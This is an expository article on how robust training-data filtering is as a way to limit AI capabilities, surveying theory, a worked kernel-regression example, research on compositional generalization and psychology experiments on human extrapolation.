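# Whether Capability Limits Set by Training Data Survive Small Changes in the Data

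## What it means to limit a capability through training data

Data curation means choosing, removing or reweighting the examples from which an AI model learns. Much of it is meant to improve data quality, as when developers delete duplicates, discard junk and balance topics. Some of it is meant to keep a model from acquiring an ability at all. For example, a developer who does not want a chatbot to help with biological weapons can leave the relevant texts out of the training data. Companies have trained language models on data filtered for this purpose, and OpenAI is one of them, according to a model card quoted in Fortune (2025). The capability boundary is the line that a developer intends the training data to set between what a model can and cannot do.

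How well such a boundary holds is an open question. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, rates data curation as the state of the art for models that anyone can download and modify, but adds that researchers do not yet understand which types of capability it works for. A model might build the missing ability from permitted material, or a little excluded material might slip in. Both concerns are about sensitivity, meaning how much the ability changes when the data change slightly.

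### How a model learns from a training distribution

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The model gets its abilities from training rather than from line-by-line programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that, during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on examples.

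When a model is trained to complete the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", it receives the first five words and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The training algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to the next example. Pre-training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset.

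Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, which consists of every example that could appear and how often each one does. Training pushes the weights towards low loss on each example in proportion to its frequency, so a developer who changes the distribution changes what the weights have to fit.

### What filtering a corpus involves

Filtering is the simplest form of curation. The developer first chooses a forget domain, the subject on which performance should fall, and a retain domain, everything on which it should stay the same. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and try to preserve performance in biology, which is closely related. After choosing the domains, the developer labels the corpus (the body of training text), removes what is labelled as forget-domain material,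 trains a model on the rest, and tests it.

Labelling each document must take little compute, because a corpus may hold hundreds of millions of documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and discard those above a chosen threshold. The two-stage version of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) starts with a keyword search and passes only documents with enough listed terms to a trained classifier. Rathi and Radford label individual tokens, since a harmless article can contain one forbidden passage.

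Every such filter misses some forget-domain material and removes some material from outside that domain. Recall is the share of forget-domain material that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed material that belongs to the forget domain. A stricter threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. If a corpus of a million documents contains 10,000 from the forget domain, a filter with 97 percent recall misses 300 of them. Those 300 are leakage, material that should have been filtered out but remains in the training data. Wrong labels are called label noise, whether they come from the classifier that decides what to filter or appear in the training examples themselves, as when a picture of a cat is labeled "dog".

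Developers can remove a whole document or work at the level of tokens. At the token level, they can leave a passage in the model's input without training the model to predict it, or they can replace the passage with a placeholder. Curation can also include rewriting. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) both filter unsafe web text and rewrite it into safer narratives.

The developer then trains the model from scratch, ideally alongside a second model with the same design and the same amount of data, but unfiltered. Without this comparison, a low score on the forget domain could mean only that the model is weak in general. Chen and colleagues draw their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models train on the same number of examples. Tests cover the forget domain, the retain domain and especially the border between them, where an overly strict filter damages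 capabilities the developer wants to keep.

Compute slowdown and recovery cost are two measures of success beyond test scores. Compute slowdown is how many times less training compute (the total amount of calculation) an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model on the forget domain. If a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute does only as well there as an unfiltered one trained with 10, the slowdown is 100. Recovery cost is the further training, in steps, tokens, operations or money, that a filtered model needs to match an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A filter may cause a large slowdown and still leave a model that needs little further training to catch up.

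### Why not simply teach the model to refuse

The usual alternative is to train on everything and then teach the model to decline certain requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes limiting a capability from shaping behaviour. Refusal training shapes behaviour, so the ability stays in the base model, and an adversary can bring it out with a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round the refusal) or some fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and others, who describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that persist underneath. A model that never acquired the knowledge has no such ability to bring out. *Deep Ignorance*, the blog post in which the non-profit research group EleutherAI presented O'Brien and colleagues' work, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb,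 which would be little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refused.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot monitor prompts, block answers or recall copies, so any protection has to be in the weights. Developers can also try to delete knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning, but Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to remove all of the harmful content with existing methods without harming other abilities.

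Filtering has its own drawbacks. Experiments are slow and expensive because testing a different filter means pre-training another model. Much of the text that filters target is also dual-use, meaning that it can serve both good and bad ends. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads is useful to vaccine researchers too.

### What a model can do beyond its examples

Limiting a model takes more than careful deletion of training data, because models do more than repeat their data. Suppose a network trains on pairs of numbers in which the second is double the first, and the first is always between 0 and 10. A question about 5.5 requires interpolation, which is answering within the range of the examples, while a question about 15 requires extrapolation, which is answering outside it. "Double the number" fits all the examples, but so does "double the number, but never go above 20". Which rule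 the network learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some answers over others that fit the data equally well.

Extrapolation can also happen when every part of a question is familiar. Suppose a network learns to name red circles, red squares and blue circles, and is then shown a blue square. Naming it correctly would be compositional extrapolation, which means answering correctly on a combination that was never in the training data but whose parts were. Coverage is the share and spread of possible combinations or lengths that the training data contain. In this example, the share is three combinations out of four. Spread matters because a corpus with 75 percent of all colour and shape pairs may have random gaps or may lack squares in every colour but one. The network's internal features also matter. A network with one feature for blue and another for square has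 what it needs to name the blue square. A conjunctive feature responds to one specific combination, such as red circle, and so supports memorizing it. A network with only conjunctive features would have none ready for a blue square.

This is why it matters whether a developer wants to exclude a fact or a skill. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (2024) applies the old distinction between "knowing that" (facts) and "knowing how" (skills) to language models. For facts, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as stored information detached from its original wording, so a model that can use a fact in any phrasing knows it, while one that can only reproduce the original sentence has memorized it. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's telephone number, by reasoning alone, so if every document that states or implies the fact is removed, the model can only guess.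 Documents that only imply a fact make filtering harder than it looks. For example, a dated news story that mentions a person's age also reveals their year of birth.

A skill is a reusable procedure, such as arithmetic or logical inference, and a model may assemble a new one from others. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), building on a formalism of Arora and Goyal, treats each piece of text as requiring a set of skills and writes C<sub>k</sub>(Σ) for the texts that need k skills at once from a stock Σ. The number of combinations grows very fast, and a stock of 1,000 skills has about 166 million different triples, far more than a developer could check for in a corpus. Even if a filter removed every example of a forbidden combination, a model might still gain the ability by combining skills it learned from the remaining text. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general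 chemistry with unrelated optimization techniques and so becomes able to help with a harmful synthesis.

O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering can durably limit precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but that it fails for propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. Skills fit neither description very well, and most dangerous abilities probably combine general competence with facts that a person would have to look up.

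### A working definition of fragility

A capability boundary is fragile if a small change in the training data produces a large change in capability. Let D be the training distribution, and let D′ be another distribution that differs from D in a fraction e of the examples, so e = 0.0001 means one document in ten thousand. Let C(D) be the forget-domain score of a model trained on D. The boundary at D is fragile if C(D′) is far above C(D) for some D′ with a small e.

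When a developer limits a capability by filtering the data, a change of size e is small if e is well below the share of the data that the developer removed. In the corpus above, the forget domain makes up 1 percent of the documents, so removing it is a change of size 0.01. Restoring all of those documents would naturally restore the ability, but that would not mean the limit was fragile.

In an invented example, guessing on a test with four options per question scores 25 percent, and the unfiltered model scores 75 percent. If the response is smooth, the score might rise in proportion to the number of leaked documents, reaching 75 percent if all 10,000 leak. A filter with 97 percent recall would then leave 300 documents and a score of 26.5 percent, while one with 96 percent recall would leave 400 documents and a score of 27 percent. If there is a threshold instead, the model might still score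 25 percent with 300 leaked documents but 70 percent with 400. The same change in the data, e = 0.0001, raises the score by half a point in the smooth case and by 45 points in the threshold case.

With a smooth response, a developer can predict a good deal about nearby corpora from one measurement, and each improvement to the filter makes the model a little safer. With a threshold, the model at 300 documents looks perfectly limited, and its score doesn't show what another hundred would do. The flat stretch below the threshold is still a safety margin for anyone who knows where it ends, but finding the end takes several training runs at different levels of leakage.

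Some jumps in measured capability come from how the test is scored. If a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, raising its success on each step from 80 to 95 percent lifts its success on the whole task from about 11 to about 60 percent, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. The jump in completed tasks may still matter most to someone worried about misuse, but it is weaker evidence that learning itself has a threshold.

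### Three small changes in data, and one that leaves the data alone

Discussions of fragile limits often fail to distinguish changes that have different causes and need different remedies. The simplest is leakage, in which the filter misses some of the data it was meant to remove. A better filter would reduce leakage.

A shift in the permitted data is harder to guard against. No forbidden document enters the corpus, but the mix of allowed ones changes, such as when it includes more general chemistry, longer worked examples, or a few more colour and shape pairs. The added coverage may enable the model to handle a combination it could not handle before. Even a filter with perfect recall cannot prevent this. To foresee the effect, a developer would have to know which permitted parts together produce the excluded ability.

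A model can also encounter new data after training, through fine-tuning or in its prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and recovery cost measures how much fine-tuning an adversary needs. Text in the prompt, such as a paper fetched by a search tool, supplies the missing information for one conversation without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues test the two routes separately, which matters because a model could resist one but not the other. Neither route is quite comparable to leakage of the same size, since a thousand documents scattered through a corpus of a million may not have the same effect as the same thousand in a row at the end of training.

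A fourth factor involves no change in the data at all. Training commonly minimizes a sum such as

average loss on the training data + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where the second term penalizes large weights and the number λ sets how heavily. The penalty is one form of regularization, which is any pressure in training that favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Change λ, and the same examples of circles and squares may yield a network that handles the blue square or one that does not. The size of the network, the length of training and the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples) can also tip the result. Here e is exactly zero. A developer who has audited every document may therefore still get a different boundary from the next training run.

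### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence bear on how sharply capabilities respond to such changes, and they have different weaknesses. Theory can prove that a dataset leaves an answer undecided, but not which answer a real network will reach. Experiments on people show how a capable learner extrapolates from examples that the experimenter controls, though people also draw on a lifetime of other learning. Experiments on small networks are the best place to look for a threshold, because researchers can vary leakage, coverage, noise and λ one at a time and retrain hundreds of times, but they use toy tasks. Filtering experiments on language and protein models use realistic data, but each point on the curve requires a full pre-training run, and a handful of points can easily miss a jump. Released models are the ones that people use and attack, but EleutherAI complains that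 developers who report filtering their data do not describe their methods, how much they removed, or what difference it made.

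## Theory of what training data leave undecided

A network trained on a filtered corpus still gives an answer when asked about something the corpus lacks, but the data alone do not determine that answer. If a function fits every training example, adding a second function that is zero on all of those examples produces a sum that fits just as well and can take any value elsewhere. Infinitely many behaviours outside the training domain are therefore consistent with the data, which is why Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation an ill-posed problem.

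A good score on the training range is little help in choosing among them. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on the curve sin(x) between −π and π. One network received x as its input, and the other received the sine and cosine of x. Both had an error of about 0.3 percent in the training range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9 percent and the second's was still 0.3 percent. The sine and cosine inputs had in effect given the second network the correct assumption that the curve repeats, but the training scores did not reveal this advantage.

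Pretraining can also supply an assumption, including a wrong one. The same researchers gave TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, data from a polynomial that stays within 1.1 percent of the sine curve in the training range but diverges sharply from the curve outside that range. TimesFM continued the data as a wave, with forecasts within 9.5 percent of the sine curve and 99.8 percent off the polynomial that produced the data.

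Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well examples from inside the range can distinguish two candidate functions. Suppose that the candidates typically differ by ε inside the range, that the measurements contain random noise of typical size σ, and that there are n examples. No test can then be right with a probability above Φ(√n × ε / 2σ) both when the first candidate is true and when the second is, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, a hundred examples allow a success rate of at most 52 percent. Suppose the learner also gets 16 examples from just outside the range, where the candidates differ by σ. The best test on those 16 alone is right 98 percent of the time, and matching that from inside the range would take at least 160,000 examples. The calculation favors the learner by assuming it has already narrowed the possibilities to two. Still,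 it gives a reason to worry about leakage, because a few examples that were meant to be excluded can be far more informative than the same number from inside the range.

When several functions fit the training data, which one is learned depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some functions over others. People and networks both have such biases, and a network's bias comes partly from how its units work. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how such a network extends its last straight piece indefinitely beyond the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that networks with S-shaped units level off to a constant instead. A ReLU network that had learned to double numbers from 0 to 10 would therefore probably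 answer about 30 when given 15, while the output of a network with S-shaped units would eventually stop rising as the input grew.

Extrapolation becomes reliable when the true function belongs to a restricted class and the learner exploits that. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives guarantees for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) predict the effect of two drugs together from data on each drug alone, a case closer to data curation. They assume that random variation between measurements acts like a small change in dose, before the body's nonlinear response, and that the interaction part of the response always moves in the same direction as that variation. The spread of responses to single drugs then contains information about doses that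 nobody gave, and with some further structural assumptions it determines the response to the pair. If the variation is instead added after the nonlinear response, single-drug data no longer determine the response to the pair.

### A worked example with two parts

In the smallest example of compositional extrapolation, each input is a pair (a, b) of zeros and ones. The training data are f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,0) = 2, and the developer holds out (1,1). Changing b from 0 to 1 adds 1, and changing a from 0 to 1 adds 2, so adding both changes gives 3 for (1,1).

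Kernel ridge regression is simple enough to solve by hand here. It predicts the value of a new input by multiplying the input's similarity to each training example by that example's coefficient and adding up the results. Each input is a pair (a, b), and the similarity of two inputs is the number of features they share. The four basic features are that a is 0, a is 1, b is 0, and b is 1. Identical pairs share two of these, pairs with one part in common share one, and pairs that differ in both parts, such as (0,0) and (1,1), share none. Adding a conjunctive feature with weight c for each pair raises the similarity of identical pairs to 2 + c and leaves the other similarities unchanged, because only identical pairs share a conjunctive feature.

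Training minimizes the sum of squared errors plus r times the sum of squared weights on the features. The ridge penalty r does the same job as λ in the introduction. At the minimum, for every training example, the prediction plus r times that example's own coefficient equals the label. Call the coefficients of (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) u, v and w, and let s = 2 + c + r. The three conditions are

s × u + v + w = 0

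u + s × v = 1

u + s × w = 2

The held-out pair (1,1) has similarity 0 to (0,0) and 1 to each of the other two examples, so the prediction is P = v + w. Adding the second and third equations gives 2u + sP = 3. The first equation gives u = −P/s. Putting that into the sum gives sP − 2P/s = 3, and therefore

P = 3s / (s² − 2)

| Training data | c | r | Prediction for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three examples | 0 | 0 | 3 |
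| All three examples | 1 | 0 | 1.29 |
| All three examples | 0 | 0.5 | 1.76 |
| (0,0) dropped | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0,0) mislabelled as 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first case, the model has features only for the parts and no penalty, and it gets the held-out pair (1,1) exactly right even after the only example of that pair is removed from the training data.

With c = 1, the model still fits all three training examples perfectly, but the conjunctive features now account for part of the fit. The parts contribute about 1.19 of the value 2 for (1,0), and the feature specific to (1,0) contributes about 0.81. Only the contributions from the parts carry over to (1,1), so the prediction there falls to 1.29. A developer who looked only at training error could not tell this model from the first.

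A penalty of 0.5 also lowers the prediction, to 1.76, but it does so by shrinking everything the model learns. The fit to the training data therefore suffers too, and the three training predictions become 0.35, 0.66 and 1.46 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Since c and r enter the formula only through their sum, a penalty of 1 would lower the held-out prediction exactly as far as c = 1 does. More data counteracts the penalty but leaves c unchanged. Repeating every example ten times, for instance, has the same effect as dividing r by ten, which raises the prediction back to 2.79.

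Dropping (0,0) removes the first equation and u from the other two. That leaves 2v = 1 and 2w = 2, so the prediction is 1.5. The example (0,0) shares no part with (1,1), but without it the data no longer determine how much of each value belongs to which part, and the model splits each value evenly. A filter based on resemblance to the forget domain would not catch such an example.

Mislabelling (0,0) as 1 changes the right-hand side of the first equation from 0 to 1, and the formula becomes (3s − 2)/(s² − 2), which is 2 when s = 2. With 1 as its baseline, the model computes 1 + 2 − 1. The whole labelling error appears in the prediction for a pair that has nothing in common with the mislabelled one.

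One example is a third of this dataset, so these two changes are far from small as measured by e, and a large corpus may not react as strongly. The prediction changes smoothly with c and r, but steeply at first. Raising either from 0 to 0.1 lowers the prediction from 3 to 2.61. If a test rounded the prediction to the nearest whole number, the model would pass until c + r reached about 0.14 and fail above that, but only the scoring would cause this jump.

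### Which combinations a kernel model can reach

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to inputs with any number of parts, each from a finite list, where the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. The worked example meets this similarity condition, and so do the representations inside very wide networks with random weights, provided that the inputs meet it.

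Their theorem states that the model's answer is always a sum of values, one for each part and one for each combination of parts that appeared together in training. They call such a computation "conjunction-wise additive". With two parts, the answer on a training pair is f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a,b). The last term can take any value, so the model can fit any training data. On a held-out pair, that term contributes nothing, so the answer is f₁(a) + f₂(b). With three parts, the model can also use the values for any pairs that appeared together in training, even if the full triple is new.

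This means that a kernel model can in principle extend some tasks to new combinations, such as addition and ordering, but not others, such as multiplication and deciding whether two items belong to the same group. It can order items by giving each one a rank and subtracting one rank from the other. For the grouping task, suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and a positive output means "same". The model must give positive outputs for (A,C) and (D,F) and negative outputs for (A,F) and (D,C). If all four pairs are new, the first two outputs add up to f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), which must be positive. The other two outputs add up to the same sum, which would also have to be negative, so the model cannot get all four pairs right.

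For kernel models, then, a developer could sort forbidden combinations by their structure. Deleting examples of a combination is weak protection if the forbidden answer is a sum of contributions from permitted parts, but it works if the answer depends on how the parts interact. However, networks that change their features during training can produce the forbidden answer even in the second case, as described below.

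### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

A kernel model can fail on a task that it could solve in principle. The drop from 3 to 1.29 in the worked example is a case of what Lippl and Stachenfeld call memorization leak. Many sets of weights fit the data, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to use all available features. If these include conjunctive features, the model fits the data partly through them, and that part of the fit does not transfer.

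They solve this exactly for a family of addition tasks. Let S be the share of the representation that each single part takes up, which is 1/(2 + c) in the worked example and at most one half. Let the training data contain every pair in which at least one part comes from a chosen set of p values, and let those values average zero, as must the full list. The model's answer on every held-out pair is then the correct sum multiplied by

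m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

If the parts are worth −4 to 4 and the model trains only on pairs that contain a zero, then p = 1. When S is 0.4, m is two thirds, and the model answers about 5.3 for 4 + 4. With four values in the set instead of one, m rises to 0.89. Answers on the excluded pairs therefore improve gradually as coverage grows, with no threshold. This formula does not depend on whether the held-out sums lie inside or outside the range of the training examples.

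The leak gets worse with depth, because in random ReLU networks the full combination takes up a growing share of the representation as layers are added. In the limit of infinite depth, it takes up the whole representation, and the network is only a look-up table for its training data.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), however, argues from a linear model and experiments on small networks that memorizing rare items helps when the model can combine them with other things it knows. It also warns that mislabelled rare items can have the opposite effect. This benefit differs from the leak, which concerns memorized combinations, because a rare item can be a part that the model needs for composition.

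The second failure, shortcut bias, produces much sharper changes. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate it with inputs made of a context and two features. The first feature determines whether the answer is category 1 or 2 in context 1, and the second feature determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each category, so the two contexts give 72 possible inputs. The hardest version of the task leaves out of training all 18 inputs in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1.

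This deletion creates an accidental pattern in the remaining 54 inputs. In context 1, 18 of the 27 inputs have category 1 as their answer, and in context 2, 18 of the 27 have category 2. A model that uses only the context is right on two thirds of its training data, and it can memorize the rest. This shortcut is wrong on every held-out input. The strategy the kernel model learns depends on the representation, and for a given task each model got either all or none of the held-out inputs right.

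An easier version of the task holds out only 8 of the 72 inputs. Context alone now gives the right answer on 9/16 of the training data, little better than chance, and a much wider range of representations leads to correct answers. Restoring 10 of the 18 excluded inputs can thus turn a model from entirely wrong to entirely right on the 8 that are still missing. The restored inputs make up about 16 percent of the new training set, which is more than a trace of leakage, but accuracy still changes abruptly. A developer who tested only the model trained on 54 inputs would see a score of zero and might attribute it to ignorance, although the model has learned a wrong rule that more data can correct.

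Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks on pairs of handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on pairs of small photographs. Each image category stood for one part, with a role assigned at random. On addition, the networks' answers to held-out pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. The answers became more accurate when the training set included more rows and columns of the table, and when the two images were moved further apart, which makes the internal features less conjunctive. On the context task, all three kinds of network did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance on the easier ones.

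The theory and the experiments agree in direction and shape but not in size. Measurements of the convolutional networks' features before training didn't predict how much too small their answers would be. Another test used 1,800 models that other researchers had trained to separate the shape, size and position of simple figures. The additive limit held on average, but the share S no longer predicted the error on held-out sums. The theory is therefore more useful to a developer for predicting which mistakes a network will make than for calculating a safety margin.

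### Rules that have exceptions

Most rules in real data have exceptions, and a model has to memorize those while applying the rule elsewhere. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) study the effect of a single exception. A learner sees that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 and so on down a list, and must infer results it has not seen, such as item 3 beating item 7. The researchers then add one result that contradicts the order. In a list of nine items, for example, item 6 beats item 4, creating a loop where 4 beats 5, 5 beats 6 and 6 beats 4. The learner should remember the loop and still rank the items on either side of it correctly.

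They solve kernel ridge regression exactly for this task. The model gives every item a rank, and its prediction for an unseen pair is the difference between the two ranks. For a training pair, it is

m × label + (1 − m) × difference in rank

where m depends on the penalty and on how conjunctive the features are. In the notation of the worked example, m is c/(c + r). With no penalty and some conjunctive features, m is 1 and the model memorizes every training result, including the exception. With no conjunctive features, m is 0 and it has only the ranks, which cannot represent a loop.

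Memorizing the exception also affects how the model applies the rule to other pairs. In the solution for nine items, the predicted margin of item 3 over item 7 depends only on c + r. The margin is 2 when this sum is close to zero, 0.30 when the sum is 0.35, and zero when the sum is 1. Above 1, the model predicts that item 7 beats item 3. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units typically corresponds to a c of about 0.35, so it gets this pair right without a penalty, but a strong enough penalty reverses the answer.

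Without the exception, the same kind of model never makes this mistake, whatever the penalty, as long as it has some features for single items. One extra training result can therefore reverse the model's answer about items 3 and 7, even though it involves neither item. Conjunctive features can store the loop, but the penalty discourages large weights on them. It also discourages large ranks, and the compromise with the smallest penalty lets the ranks rise from item 4 to item 6, against the true order. Neighbouring items have ranks tied to those two, so item 3 moves down and item 7 moves up. A larger penalty strengthens the effect. Developers often use such penalties to improve performance on new examples of a familiar kind, but Cheng and Lippl point out that here the penalty damages performance on unfamiliar kinds.

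They tested the theory by fine-tuning four small language models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3.5 families, on invented rankings of sports teams and on poker hands. When the training data contained no exception, the models generally ranked unseen pairs correctly. When the data contained one, they still did so within the stretches before and after the loop, but results across the loop varied, and some models were wrong more often than right. The theory also predicted what happened when the researchers trained only the final layer and increased the penalty: accuracy on item 3 against item 7 eventually fell below chance, while accuracy within a stretch never did. As predicted, lengthening the ordered stretches also reduced accuracy more than lengthening the loop.

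Some results did not match the theory. With low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that restricts weight changes to a small number of directions, tightening the restriction did not act like a larger penalty and often improved memory of the loop. Prior knowledge also mattered. On rankings without exceptions, most models learned the true order of poker hands better than the reverse, which the theory cannot account for because it treats all items as interchangeable.

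### Networks that change their features

These results describe models whose features stay fixed while training adjusts how much each one contributes to the output. Some networks behave this way. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that in this "lazy" regime the weights barely move from their starting values and training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, but that practical networks often operate far from this limit. In the "rich" or feature-learning regime, the features adapt to the task.

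Feature learning can change which combinations a network can handle. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks to decide whether two items belong to the same group, a task that kernel models cannot extend to new pairs. Networks with large starting weights stayed lazy and failed, while networks with very small starting weights learned features and succeeded on the same data. Their units came to treat all members of a group alike, so a unit that had learned from the pairs (A,B) and (B,C) also responded correctly to (A,C). *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast for judging whether two symbols are the same or different. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed a lot of data, while rich (feature-learning) networks learned the concept.

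Feature learning can also remove the memorization leak. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained rich ReLU networks on addition using the pairs that contain −4 or 4, the networks got all the held-out sums right. Networks trained on the pairs that contain 0 still gave answers that were too small. Contrary to the kernel formula, performance depended on whether the held-out sums lay within the range of the training examples.

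In the worked example, a penalty weakens composition, and its effect disappears as r shrinks to zero. Regularization may behave differently in networks that learn features. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues, 2026) proves that in these networks even a vanishingly small penalty can change which solution training reaches. It can push the weights in directions that leave every training prediction the same but alter predictions elsewhere. The change can be for the better. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moderate penalty on the weights can drive a network to learn the features it needs for unseen sums. A developer therefore cannot tell from the kernel theory whether a larger λ will make an excluded combination harder or easier to reach.

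The kernel results probably apply best to fine-tuning, where weights often change very little, and Cheng and Lippl's language-model experiments support this. The results may also apply beyond fine-tuning. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. As training data increased, kernel models first found a solution that worked on new tasks, then lost it as they memorized the training tasks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, memorized through the same statistics of the training tasks that the kernel theory had predicted. However, fine-tuning does not always stay in the lazy regime, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that regimes between lazy and rich can generalize better than both extremes.

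## Experiments on how people extrapolate functions

Any finite set of examples is consistent with many functions, so people, like networks, need some bias to answer questions outside the range they have seen. Psychologists study this bias by teaching people an invented relationship between two quantities and then asking about values not shown in training. As in data curation, the experimenter decides which examples the learner gets.

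### The function-learning task

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, tested 108 students on what became the standard version of the task. A bar on the screen showed the amount of an unknown substance on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set a second bar, on a scale from 0 to 250, to predict how much arousal that amount would cause, and then saw the correct level. All 200 training trials used amounts between 30 and 70. The 45 test trials that followed gave no feedback and were split equally among amounts below, inside and above the training range.

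Each student learned a straight line, a curve that rises more and more slowly, or a quadratic curve that peaks at 50. The average error was 2.4 units by the end of training and 3.2 units for new amounts inside the training range. Outside that range, most students' answers continued in the right direction, well past any answer they had seen, but their errors grew and followed a pattern.

The pattern is clearest for the quadratic curve, y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which falls from about 177 at both edges of the training range to about 2 at x = 0 and x = 100. A straight line that continued the slope at either edge would fall only to about 77. Students who extrapolated in both directions averaged 63 at the low end and 81 at the high end, much closer to the straight line than to the curve. However, students were not simply following a rule of drawing straight lines, since those who had learned the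 linear function gave answers below the true line on both sides of the training range.

DeLosh and colleagues also varied the spacing of the training points. Students saw 8, 20 or 50 different amounts, spread evenly over the same range, with 200 trials in total in every case. The spacing had no reliable effect on how fast they learned or how well they extrapolated. There were 12 students for each combination of function and spacing, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. But the result fits Aguilar and colleagues' mathematical argument that extra examples from inside a range reveal little about what lies outside it. People seem to have some grasp of this. *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023) reports that when people can choose their own training points, they follow a simple policy that reduces uncertainty at the extremes.

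Learners with the same training score could extrapolate very differently. Of the 36 students who learned the quadratic curve, 29 extrapolated on both sides of the training range and five on the low side only. The other two repeated answers from training, as if they had stored a list of examples. These differences would not have shown up in the training trials or in tests on new amounts inside the range. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues later described learners who extrapolate as rule learners and those who repeat trained answers as exemplar learners, and linked the difference to working memory capacity, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*.

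### Straight lines and separate rules

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, in *Iterated learning* (2007), measured people's expectations about functions by passing data along chains of learners. The first person in a chain learned a set of points, and each person's answers became the training data for the next. Each learner's answers mix the data with the learner's own bias, so after enough steps only the shared bias remains. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Whatever the starting data, later participants tended towards the line y = x, according to *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015), which reviews this research and proposes a model of it.

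People can also hold several rules at once. Lucas and colleagues describe a study of firefighters who learned how wind speed and ground slope affect the spread of a fire. They learned one relationship for fires labelled as ordinary forest fires and another for those labelled as "back burns", which crews set deliberately to limit later damage. Psychologists call this knowledge partitioning. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004), in *Population of Linear Experts*, define it as knowledge held in independent parcels that may contradict one another. In their three experiments, people's answers implied several overlapping straight lines even when no label separated them and a single curve could have fit the data.

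Their model of this behaviour contains many linear functions and learns which to use for each input. At some inputs, people's answers cluster around two values, so the average would not describe any individual's answer. Only a model of this kind reproduces the two clusters. Because of partitioning, a test that asks a question in one way may reveal one rule and miss another that contradicts it.

### Rules, similarity and kernels

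Early theories assumed that people choose a family of functions, such as polynomials, and estimate the coefficients. Someone who learned the right line this way would do equally well inside and outside the training range, but the students DeLosh and colleagues tested did not. Similarity-based theories assume that people store examples and answer a new question by blending the answers to similar ones. Blending works well between examples but can hardly produce an answer larger than any in training.

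DeLosh and colleagues combined the two ideas in a model where the learner recalls the most similar example and then continues in a straight line, using the slope between neighbouring examples. Of the four models they compared, this one came closest to the students' answers. But Lucas and colleagues point out that it cannot account for people who extrapolate along curves or hold two rules at once.

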